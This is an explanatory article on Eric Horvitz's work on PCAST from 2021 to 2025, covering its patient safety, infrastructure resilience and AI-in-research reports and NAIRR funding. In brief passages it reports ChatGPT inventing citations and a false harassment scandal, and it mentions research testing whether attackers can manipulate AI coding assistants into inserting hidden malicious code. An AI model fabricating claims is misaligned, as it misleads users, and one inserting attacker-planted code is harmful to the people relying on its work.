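# Eric Horvitz on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, 2021 to 2025

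## Horvitz's appointment and work on the council, 2021 to 2025

Eric Horvitz is a physician and computer scientist, and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. From September 2021 to January 2025 he sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts who advise the US president. He co-led two of its studies, one on patient safety and one on the resilience of infrastructure that depends on computers. He also served on the generative AI working group that prepared the council's April 2024 report on AI in scientific research.

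Horvitz came to the council with a long record in medicine and AI policy. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD*, his research spans machine learning, reasoning and how people and AI systems work together, and he has worked for decades on AI in health care. He served on the National Security Commission on AI, which conducted a study for Congress, and co-founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other groups together on responsible AI. At Microsoft, he set up the Aether Committee, which advises the company on AI safety and ethics.

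### Rules and appointment

Presidents have had boards of scientific advisers since Eisenhower's time, and George H. W. Bush assembled the first one called PCAST in 1990. Each new president forms a new council, and its members need no Senate confirmation, as Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber explain in *Biden Names President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021). President Biden created his council on 27 January 2021 through *Executive Order 14007* (White House, 2021). Under that order, members answer requests for advice from the president or the president's science adviser, receive travel expenses but no pay, and may create ad hoc groups to help them.

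The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside panels that advise the government, makes much of this work public. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), written for the council that preceded Biden's, describes the Act's requirements. Anyone may file comments, and meetings are open to the public unless the energy secretary closes all or part of one. Before the October 2021 meeting, officials announced in the Federal Register (2021) that they would post public comments online and supply minutes within 45 days to people who asked by email.

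A report starts in a working group, which can include people from outside the council. The group prepares a text and the full council votes on it. Biden's order includes no step for federal agencies to clear the report, but the administration takes part in the work through the president's science adviser, who is always a co-chair, and staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who help with it. The council cannot bind anyone. Its duties under the 2019 charter were "solely advisory", and Biden's order also gave it only the task of advising.

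Biden named Horvitz to the council on 22 September 2021. Accounts give the council's size as 26, 27, 28 or 30, depending on whether they mean its original limit, its appointees or its total membership at a given time. Biden's January order set a limit of 26, which he raised to 32 that September. He then named 27 people, including Horvitz, who joined three co-chairs: the bioengineer Frances Arnold, the geophysicist Maria Zuber and the science adviser Eric Lander. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) gives the resulting total of 30. Departures later reduced the total, including co-chairs, to 28 and finally to 27.

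### Patient safety

Horvitz's first study as co-lead was with Joe Kiani, the founder and chief executive of the medical device company Masimo. Their working group had four council members and six outsiders, including a former head of the federal Medicare agency and a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. PCAST sent the report, *A Transformational Effort on Patient Safety*, to Biden on 7 September 2023.

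The council opened with federal inspectors' finding that nearly 25 percent of Medicare patients were harmed during hospital stays in October 2018. The inspectors judged that better care could have prevented more than 40 percent of those harms. A 2023 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported almost the same rate of harm but put the preventable share at about a quarter. That is a large gap for a programme whose stated goal is to approach zero preventable harm. The council acknowledged that counting methods conflict and asked for better ones. Most counts rely on voluntary incident reports, and the council noted a concern that the hospitals posing the greatest risk often report the least, which makes them look safer than they are. It also cited an estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables more than 500,000 Americans a year.

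The council's reading of the problem was that hospitals already had many of the remedies, such as surgical checklists and structured handovers between shifts, and had adopted them unevenly. Most of its four recommendations therefore concern leadership and incentives:

- The president should appoint a patient safety coordinator in the White House, and the health department should set up an independent National Patient Safety Team, modelled on a joint government and industry team in commercial aviation, to study failures without assigning punishment.
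- Health agencies should list the most serious harms and the proven ways to prevent them, and hospitals should report on those harms publicly at least once a year.
- Agencies should bring patients and families into the work, and collect the data needed to reduce disparities in harm between groups.
- The government should fund a ten-year research programme and make the military and veterans' hospitals into models of safe care within five years.

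The second item was to be enforced through Medicare payments. When a patient was harmed in a hospital, Medicare would pay for the original treatment and the care the harm made necessary only if the hospital had put the proven practices in place. The council recognized that the penalties could fall hardest on hospitals serving poor communities and asked for close monitoring of that effect.

The council discussed AI under the research heading. It said medical AI so far consisted largely of research prototypes with limited deployment, but saw promise in systems that help with diagnosis, warn of overlooked precautions or draft handover notes. It called for an "AI for Patient Safety" programme in which health agencies would pool data sets, models and advice on fitting AI into hospital routines. It also asked for testing of large language models, and thought about their regulation, before hospitals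 relied on them in clinical decisions.

### Cyber-physical resilience

Horvitz also co-led work on PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) with Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud. Seven council members and four outsiders worked on the report, which the council sent to the president on 27 February 2024. A cyber-physical system is a physical system, such as a power grid or a water plant, that relies on computers for sensing, control or communication. Resilience here means that the system keeps running, perhaps at a lower level, after it loses some of its parts.

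The council argued that attacks will sometimes succeed and components will sometimes fail, so the aim should be to limit the damage. It cited the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, after which the operators shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for four days, partly because they did not understand how their digital and physical systems depended on each other. It also cited an outdated crew-scheduling system that led Southwest Airlines to cancel 16,700 flights in December 2022, and the failure of a single federal alert system that delayed about 9,000 flights a month later. The council described no attacker in either airline case, which is why it treated accidents and attacks together.

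The first of the four recommendations was that each sector set a minimum level of service, such as "no more than X people" without water "for more than Y days", and test whether it could meet that standard under stress. Sectors would also track leading indicators, which measure readiness for future trouble, in place of the hundreds of retrospective metrics that companies already report. The second recommendation was for a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, a classified map of infrastructure that would show single points of failure before an adversary found them. The council also wanted more staff and clearer authority for the agencies that oversee each sector, and more involvement from company boards and chief executives. It rejected a federal backstop for cyber insurance, which several people had urged it to support, arguing that companies would then invest less in their own protection.

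In an appendix devoted to AI, the council expected hostile states and criminals to use AI to design multi-step attacks "at an unprecedented pace", and expected defenders to benefit from the same technology. It called for defenders to adopt AI quickly and for a dedicated, high-priority analysis of both the technology and the capabilities of likely adversaries.

The effects of the two studies are harder to establish. In its farewell letter, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025), the council wrote that the Department of Homeland Security and industry leaders were advancing the cyber-physical goals. On patient safety, it claimed only that it had worked with the administration to engage more partners and spread proven practices. Neither statement identifies a rule, a budget line or a new office, and a departing council has reason to give a high estimate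 of its own influence. The health department launched the federal alliance of health systems for patient safety the year before the council's report on the subject, so the alliance does not count as adoption either. A new president took office days after the letter, and it remains unclear how many of the proposals survived to 2026.

### What can be attributed to Horvitz

Both reports list the working group, co-leads first, with a note that the full council reviewed and approved the text. It is fair to credit Horvitz as co-lead of both studies, one with Kiani and the other with Venables. But staff, outside members and a contractor helped prepare the reports, and the whole council adopted them, so it is not fair to quote either one as his opinion. He has a weaker claim to the 2024 AI report because he was a member of its working group but did not lead it.

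The AI pages of the patient safety report cite at least four research papers that Horvitz co-wrote, on subjects such as predicting hospital readmissions and how doctors work with AI on medical images. The first source in the AI appendix on infrastructure is his May 2022 written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. These citations make it likely that he shaped the passages, but they don't show that he wrote them.

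Views found only in a report should be attributed to the council, but other records are better sources for Horvitz's own views. He gave the Senate testimony under his own name. In a recorded discussion at CSET, a security and technology policy centre at Georgetown University, he explained the infrastructure recommendations with Venables and Georgianna Shea, an outside member of their group. The minutes of the council's public meetings are a third source.

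### Executives advising on their own industry

Horvitz was one of several technology executives on the council. Thomas and colleagues noted at the time that Nvidia, AMD and Google also had people there. All of these companies stood to gain or lose from federal policy on computing. Companies with people on the council also had a stake in the subjects of the two studies. Masimo sells noninvasive patient monitors, and the report that Kiani co-led lists noninvasive monitoring among the technologies with great promise for safety. Microsoft and Google sell cloud and AI services, and the infrastructure report urges rapid adoption of AI for defence. Its appendix also commends the Partnership on AI, which Horvitz co-founded, and the findings of the commission he had served on.

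Other recommendations went against the interests of the same companies. The council wanted makers of medical devices to open their data feeds, and suggested risk ratings for devices. It said infrastructure risk might be concentrated in a few suppliers of services such as cloud and software, and asked officials to work with those suppliers to reduce it. The texts alone do not clearly show that the co-leads favoured their employers.

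The safeguards are mostly procedural: open meetings, public comments, and approval by the council. In February 2024, only six of the council's 28 members gave a company as their employer. The 2019 charter also made outside members special government employees, which subjects them to federal ethics law. The difficulty remains that the people who know an industry best often work in it. The Computing Research Association welcomed the appointments in *White House Announces New Members to the President's Council of Advisors* (Mosley, 2021) and singled out the computer scientists, Horvitz first, for their research.

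The sharper published criticism concerns the next council. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told R&D World that it was rife with conflicts of interest. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* contrasts it with earlier councils of doctors, academics and research scientists. That description is slightly too favorable to the earlier councils, since Biden's included two sitting chief executives of technology companies, Kiani and AMD's Lisa Su. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, says more accurately that past councils did recruit from industry, but usually chose technical and scientific leaders rather than chief executives, a pattern Horvitz fits.

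### The farewell letter and the next council

The council held its last meeting on 10 January 2025. Five days later it sent a farewell letter signed by all 27 members, including Horvitz. In much of the letter, the members defended federal research funding. They wrote that companies' own research was growing fast but depended on public research for new inventions and on publicly supported universities for trained staff. Many of the signatories worked at companies, and they cited that experience as evidence. The members credited Biden with a 24 percent rise in federal research spending between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, and regretted that Congress had since declined to support his requests. They put the growth in China's research spending at 10 percent that year.

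President Trump replaced the council days after taking office. His order of 23 January 2025 revoked Biden's, allowed the new council up to 24 members and set it to last two years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The seats stayed empty for fourteen months. FedScoop reported that House Democrats wrote to the White House a few weeks before the first appointments to ask what the council was doing while the administration tried to cut federal science agencies.

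On 25 March 2026 Trump named 13 members to the new council, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The co-chairs were David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist, whereas Trump's first council had eight among its 15 people. Su was the only member to return from Biden's council, and Fortune (2026) noted that no one from Microsoft was included. The White House promised further appointments. The council's term ends on 23 January 2027 unless the president extends it.

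## The generative AI working group of 2023

The group that prepared the council's April 2024 report on AI in research began by asking the public, in May 2023, how to protect citizens from AI-generated disinformation and manipulation. The council had already begun to concentrate on science when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the order made AI in research the group's subject. The report made recommendations on computing power, data and the conduct of research.

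### The April meeting with Biden

The council met Biden in the White House State Dining Room on 4 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members had prepared in closed session, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2023). Biden spoke in public for about four minutes. In *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), he said that AI could help with disease and climate change but also carried risks for society, the economy and national security. He named bias and disinformation among the problems, and said companies were responsible for making sure their products were safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

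Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* that the rest of the meeting was private, so it is not known what Horvitz or any other member told Biden that day.

### Nine members and five questions

The council launched its working group on generative AI on 13 May. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led it. The other members were Horvitz, Bill Dally of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Phil Venables of Google, the economist Jon Levin, the physicist Saul Perlmutter and the computational scientist William Press. Four of the nine worked for companies that sell AI services or the chips that run them.

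In its invitation to the public, PCAST described generative AI broadly. It mentioned the design of drugs, proteins and materials, advice for doctors and faster programming, and on the other side disinformation, impersonation, bias and loss of privacy. The group planned to consult experts through the year and then make recommendations to the president. It accepted written submissions of up to five pages until 1 August and especially wanted answers to five questions, which were much narrower than the introduction. They asked how to:

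- give people reliable access to trustworthy information, and confirm that a piece of media really comes from its claimed source
- deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe
- develop technologies, policies and infrastructure to detect and counter AI-generated disinformation
- keep AI-generated noise from drowning out the public's contact with elected representatives
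- help everyone, including leaders in science, politics and industry, learn to recognize AI-generated misinformation and impersonation.

None of the questions concerns scientific research, but the group seems to have meant them as a starting point. An announcement reposted on the web forum LessWrong, *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, gives disinformation and deepfakes as the "initial focus" and allows for later requests on other aspects of the technology. Deepfakes are AI-made images, recordings or videos that show people doing or saying things they never did. The announcement also sets the condition that any remedy should not sacrifice free speech or the public's engagement with officials.

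### Horvitz's earlier work on deepfakes

Horvitz had already worked on confirming where media comes from. In *AMP: Authentication of Media via Provenance* (2020), he and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, proposed a system in which publishers issue a signed record for each picture or video. A browser could look up the record and confirm the source. They expected fakes to improve until software could no longer detect them, so they preferred to certify authentic material. In 2021 Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops an open technical standard for such records.

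In his 2022 paper *On the Horizon: Interactive and Compositional Deepfakes*, Horvitz warned of fakes that could impersonate someone in a live conversation. He also described campaigns that would combine many fakes with real events over time to build a convincing false history.

He therefore already had his own technical position on the group's original subject when he joined, and his employer had a stake in the standard that followed from that position. The overlap does not show that Horvitz drafted the five questions, and it is unclear who did.

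### The May panels

Six outside experts spoke at the council's public session in San Diego on 19 May. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), cover their talks in detail. Horvitz attended, but the minutes leave out the members' questions and comments, so they contain nothing about his views.

Three of the six spoke about science. Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia, described a language model that she and colleagues had trained on viral and bacterial genomes. After further training on coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic, it predicted later ones, including delta and omicron. She also presented a weather model that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing ones, which lets forecasters run many more scenarios and better judge the risk of extreme weather. Demis Hassabis,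 the chief executive of Google DeepMind, talked about AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein in seconds, while laboratory work can take years. His team had published predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University expected AI to move into the physical world through robotics, and pointed out that industry increasingly dominated AI research and hiring. She and her team were arguing for a national research effort to counter this.

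The panel on society was less confident. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave examples of ChatGPT inventing citations and, in one case, a sexual harassment scandal involving a law professor. He wanted research on how to evaluate such models, since they lack the built-in measures of success that earlier systems had. He also thought chatbots could help job applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds write the kind of cover letter employers expect.

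Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was mainly concerned with AI's effect on workers. Since about 1980, he argued, companies had used digital technology to automate tasks without creating new ones for the workers they displaced, and wages at the bottom had fallen. AI could continue the pattern. He also described a loop in which models fill the internet with their mistakes and developers train new models on that text. He thought developers could design better models, such as ones that give accurate sources and let users question their reasoning, but he doubted that the industry would build them without a large regulatory shock.

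Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, addressed the group's five questions most directly. Her slides for the session, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (2023), began with AI as a threat to democracy. Most people in her experiments could not tell AI-written text from human writing, and she feared that they might stop believing anything they read. She also worried about astroturfing, or faking broad public support for a policy. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules, of which only 6 percent were unique. The repetition exposed the campaigns, but that clue would disappear if a language model wrote a different letter each time.

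Kreps and her Cornell colleague Douglas Kriner had tested this with legislators' mail, using a method they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each one. Kreps and Kriner gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and had it write new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. The researchers used replies to measure how credible the letters seemed, assuming that a busy office would ignore one that was plainly robotic.

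Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the AI letters, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. On gun control and health care the rates were almost the same. On education the AI letters drew more replies, though the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about four percentage points. (In the council's minutes the letters also go to members of Congress, but Kreps and Kriner report sending them only to state legislators.)

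The experiment is better evidence that AI letters pass as human than that they influence policy, since a reply does not mean that a legislator changed position. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, an advocacy group, saw the reliance on email as a limitation, because legislators spend more time reaching people on platforms such as social media. Some offices noticed mistakes, and one questioned a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Kreps and Kriner expected such errors to become rarer as models improved, and they have.

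### What the public asked for

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy and research group, responded on 14 May, the day after the invitation appeared. In a preliminary statement excerpted in its *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI*, CAIDP asked the council to consider its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI, reply meaningfully to the public's proposals, and avoid a "balancing" framing. The invitation had called for a balance between encouraging innovation and limiting harm, and had warned that the working group could not promise to correspond about every submission.

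Public Citizen (2023), a consumer advocacy organization, thought the dangers justified an extended pause in developing generative AI but did not expect one. It mainly asked for a law requiring labels on all AI-generated content, including text. It also wanted a ban on deepfakes in elections, licences for developers of large models and an open provenance standard to complement the labels. In response to two of the group's questions, it advised officials not to make it harder to comment on proposed rules, because even small obstacles discourage real people, and not to teach the public to look for AI fakes. It thought such teaching could weaken trust further and would probably fail as the fakes improved.

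Accountable Tech (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns for changes to online platforms, focused more on existing law. It argued that statutes against voter intimidation and foreign interference already applied to people who used AI, and that the government should enforce them. It wanted officials to make clear that AI companies have no immunity under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Like Public Citizen, it asked for common standards for tracing content, and it named C2PA as a start. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, emphasized how academic research could address the risks.

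Public Citizen and Accountable Tech supported the kind of standard that Horvitz and his employer, Microsoft, had worked on, but neither considered it enough. Both mainly demanded binding rules on companies, including Microsoft.

### The September briefing

The council returned briefly to the original subject at its public meeting on 8 September, during a session surveying the social sciences. Josh Tucker, a political scientist at New York University and one of three speakers, reported that people who search online to check a false story become more likely to believe it. This finding complicates efforts to counter false stories by teaching people to check what they read.

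On 27 September members met Biden again, at a hotel in San Francisco. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), he said that AI could transform research and promised executive action that fall. He also said that 15 American companies had begun carrying out voluntary AI safety commitments, including watermarking AI-generated images so that people can identify them.

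Horvitz was present, but there is no record that he spoke. *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins, 2023) lists him among the participants but names only Biden, the science adviser Arati Prabhakar and the council co-chair Maria Zuber in the speaking programme. Reporters then left the room. In its summary of the closed part, PCAST noted that members discussed the patient safety report and several uses of AI in research, but did not name the speakers. Horvitz may well have contributed to that discussion, since he had co-led the patient safety study.

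The summary gives better evidence of the change of subject. It does not mention disinformation. The examples that members discussed with Biden were predicting extreme weather, designing new materials and understanding the origins of the universe, and all three fields reappear in the group's presentation of April 2024.

### The executive order

A month later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, in which he asked the council for a report on the potential role of AI in "research aimed at tackling major societal ...". Tao told the council in April 2024, according to PCAST's minutes, that other agencies and groups were to examine AI's effects on national security, education and labour markets. The order gave the Department of Commerce the work on authenticating content, tracing its provenance and labelling AI-generated media, which was closest to the group's original questions.

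The order determined what the group would write about, but it cannot fully explain the choice of topic, given what members had discussed with Biden in September. Prabhakar was both Biden's science adviser and a co-chair of the council, so the council's own interests may have influenced the request. It is unclear who proposed the request.

By April 2024 the group had a tenth member, John Banovetz of 3M, and called itself the "Working group on AI" in its slides, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024). The slides also described the effects of AI outside scientific research as "beyond the scope of this report". But the 21 people the group had consulted included Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, an expert on detecting manipulated media, and three specialists in content provenance: Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, Andy Parsons of Adobe and Jatin Aythora of the BBC. These four would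 have been odd choices for a study of AI in laboratories, so the group probably did some work on its first subject before setting it aside.

The group is not known to have published any advice on disinformation. PCAST's *2023 Meetings* (2023) lists five reports and one letter that the council considered at its public meetings that year, none of them on that subject. The group's only known report is the one on research, which McKenzie (2024), in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, counted among several initiatives completed in response to the order.

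President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to *PCAST*, an unofficial web page about the council. The revocation cancelled the order's instructions to other agencies, including those on content provenance, but the council had already delivered its report nine months earlier.

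## The April 2024 report on compute, data and collaboration

The council unanimously approved *Supercharging Research* on 23 April 2024, at the end of a one-hour public video meeting. The White House (2024) released it six days later. The working group's leaders, Terence Tao and Laura Greene, presented it under three aims: to empower human scientists, to use AI responsibly and to share the resources that AI requires. Responsible use depends on sharing, because researchers can check a model for errors and bias only if they have access to it.

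The report covers seven areas of science: new materials, semiconductor design, climate and extreme weather, fundamental physics, human behaviour and institutions, basic life sciences, and medical and other applications of the life sciences. The two leaders were not equally hopeful about new materials. Tao told the council that AI had already predicted millions of new stable materials. Greene, who works on materials whose electrons interact strongly, known as correlated electron materials, said nobody in her field believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials of this kind.

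The council made five recommendations:

1. Expand the sharing of basic AI resources, chiefly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).
2. Expand secure access to federal data sets for approved research.
3. Support AI research that joins universities, companies, government laboratories and federal agencies.
4. Adopt principles of responsible, transparent and trustworthy AI use at every stage of research.
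5. Encourage new ways of fitting AI assistance into scientific work.

### Access to advanced models

The largest AI models are often proprietary, and their owners let only some researchers use them. PCAST argued that this hinders science because other groups cannot easily check or adapt work that relies on a closed model. It also feared an "AI monoculture", in which research depends on very few suppliers or model designs. Science benefits when people try different methods, so a monoculture could leave better answers undiscovered. Researchers were already leaving universities and government because of high costs and the much higher pay in industry.

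As a remedy, the council recommended building NAIRR in full. NAIRR is a proposed national facility that would give researchers computing power (often called compute), data, models and training. Before the working group existed, the National Security Commission on AI, on which Horvitz served, had promoted the idea, and in 2020 Congress had ordered a task force to plan it.

The National Science Foundation launched a two-year pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) on 24 January 2024. The council judged the pilot too small to match leading companies or comparable programmes abroad, such as a £300 million British one. It thought NAIRR held promise for developing smaller models that need less computing but are good enough for many research tasks. Its source on such models was a Microsoft blog post about the company's own Phi-2.

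The council put the cost of the full facility at about $500 million a year for six years, or $3 billion, and attributed the estimate to the task force. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) gives a lower total of $2.6 billion, or about $433 million a year, which the council seems to have rounded up. Of the $2.6 billion, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with a new investment of $750 million every two years. The organization running the facility would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million. When the council voted, Congress had appropriated no dedicated money, and Tao told members that the pilot ran on donated resources.

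### What Horvitz said about the pilot

Andrea Goldsmith, Princeton's dean of engineering, asked how universities and researchers without enough computing could take part in AI-assisted science. Horvitz answered by talking about the NAIRR pilot. According to the paraphrase in PCAST's minutes, he said the pilot aimed to give priority to requests from regions that usually lack computing resources, and that its first call for proposals focused on responsible uses of AI that address fairness, bias, safety and reliability.

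Goldsmith replied that writing a proposal for computing time can itself be hard, which might work against wider access. Tao thought a longer-term answer might be to put scientific foundation models on platforms such as NAIRR. Because these models have already been trained on broad data at great cost, individual researchers could adapt them with far less computing.

In the minutes, Horvitz explains how the pilot works but does not argue for funding it. Bill Dally of Nvidia argued for it, calling it critical to authorize and fund NAIRR immediately and warning that underinvestment could end the United States' lead in AI research. He cited India's plan to spend $1.2 billion on national AI infrastructure as evidence. Like every other member, Horvitz endorsed the call for full funding with his vote.

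### NAIRR since 2024

The pilot continued after the change of president. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of the agency's first budget request under Trump, proposed keeping it as a "proof of concept" for a possible full facility. For fiscal year 2026, the House committee proposed $25 million and the Senate committee proposed $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The final agreement provided $30 million, Federal Budget IQ reported. That is about 7 percent of the task force's yearly average.

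Donations filled some of the gap. Brooks (2025) reported in *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation* that the cloud company Voltage Park would give the pilot one million hours of computing. If an hour means one processor running for an hour, the gift equals about 114 processors running for a year. That is useful to many small projects but far too little to train a leading model.

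According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the pilot has reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. Some of the projects provide the kind of independent scrutiny that the council wanted. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Another project, at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. But the totals do not show how much computing each team received, so they are weak evidence that the gap between universities and companies has narrowed.

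The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and Government Executive (2026) reported that it was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and will receive $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The two will run a single national portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data. By the time of the announcement, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch. The award is $7 million a year, little more than a tenth of what the task force had proposed for running the facility, and pays mainly for coordination and support rather than large new computers.

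NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs in August 2026. The programme resembles the regional priority that Horvitz had described, since it is meant to widen access to computing through local partnerships. However, NSF presented the hubs as a response to a different report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, so they are not good evidence of the council's influence.

Congress has been slower to establish NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not pass that Congress. In June 2026 the committee approved a new version by 29 votes to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also describes a separate draft that would combine NAIRR with a federal override of state AI laws. That could tie a facility both parties support to a more divisive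 question. If the CREATE AI Act passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money separately.

### Larger programmes for AI in science

Much larger sums have gone to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced 278 awards totaling up to $5 billion. NSF added $400 million over four years for 20 "AI-programmable cloud laboratories", according to Skinner, writing for the nonprofit SSTI. The president's 2027 budget request also included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the energy department's Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, R&D World reported.

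This spending supports the council's general aim of accelerating science with AI. But most of it goes to selected projects and laboratories, so it does less to address the problem behind the first recommendation. NAIRR was designed for a broad range of users, including students, small businesses and universities with little computing of their own.

Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser meanwhile expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Trump requested about $4 billion for NSF, down from $8.75 billion, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI, slightly more than AI received in 2024. Under that request, NSF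 would keep its support for AI about level but spend far less on the research in which scientists might use it.

### Access to federal data

The second recommendation concerns data the government already holds. The council gave examples of what researchers could do with more of it. Declassified satellite images could improve wildfire predictions, and agencies' records of damage from extreme weather could improve catastrophe models. Anonymized health records could help researchers assess patient safety measures, an example the council took from the study Horvitz had co-led.

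Many of these data sets contain personal information, so agencies cannot simply publish them. One solution is controlled access, in which approved researchers work with confidential records under security rules. The council wanted to expand two existing efforts of this kind, the National Secure Data Service Demonstration and the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Another solution is to release data in a form that protects individuals. The council named four methods that can help with one or the other:

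- Differential privacy adds controlled random noise to results.
- Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data while they remain encrypted.
- Federated learning trains a shared model at several sites, such as hospitals, which exchange updates to the model and keep their records.
- Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones.

The council warned that none of these gives absolute privacy, which it considered impossible, but thought they could greatly reduce leaks.

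A method of answering questions about a data set satisfies differential privacy if adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The data holder chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection.

Suppose a researcher asks how many patients in a database have a certain disease (this example is not from the council's report). One person can change the count by at most 1, so the keeper can satisfy the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8. The noise will change the answer by no more than 6 about 95 percent of the time.

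The noise usually changes the published count by no more than 6 in either direction. Few researchers would mind that difference if the true count is 1,000, but if it is 3, the published number will be zero or less about 11 percent of the time. The keeper must also limit the number of questions, because the ε values of successive answers add up and someone who could ask the same question repeatedly could average out the noise.

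The method therefore works worst for small groups. This limits the council's plans, since the economist Jon Levin had told members that AI tools could now measure how federal programmes affect smaller populations. Such work may need controlled access to exact records, and even then researchers would have to be careful about what they publish.

The council also wanted agencies to use AI to help turn raw federal data into well-organized research databases, a task that takes experts a lot of time. It supported rules requiring scientists to share data from federally funded research, and wanted agencies to develop and enforce those rules further.

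Since then, there has been more progress on preparing data than on opening confidential records. NSF selected ten data sets for the NAIRR pilot and created a programme for national data systems, which received $83 million in July 2026. The House Science Committee also approved a bill, again by 29 votes to 0, that would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data for AI training. An amendment requires those guidelines to follow privacy law. Neither the NSF programme nor the bill is mainly about giving approved researchers access to sensitive records.

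The council endorsed NSF's public access policy, among other efforts, but House appropriators have moved in the opposite direction on mandatory sharing. In their report on the 2027 budget, they told NSF to stop carrying out the previous administration's public access policies, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. The report accompanies a spending bill and is not law, but agencies have reason to take it seriously because the same committee helps set their budgets.

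### Working with companies

The council's third recommendation was more joint research by universities, companies, government laboratories and agencies. American companies were investing tens of billions of dollars in AI research, while NSF had recently announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes. Many researchers move between universities and companies or work for both. The council thought funding agencies might need to be more flexible about how they work with industry and which researchers they support. It suggested that partners could build public scientific databases, design new kinds of quantum computer or create multimodal foundation models, which combine several types of data.

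Companies can contribute computing, money and expertise, but the council cautioned that their commercial incentives may differ from a project's public and scientific goals. It advised partners to make sure that the two align, and to settle intellectual property rights and licensing plans at the outset. It did not specify what an agency should do if a company's interests changed halfway through a project.

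One later partnership closely resembles the council's proposal. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The project will develop fully open models for fields such as biology and materials science, which removes much of the risk that a company will later restrict access to the results. Nvidia can still benefit, since researchers need chips to run open models.

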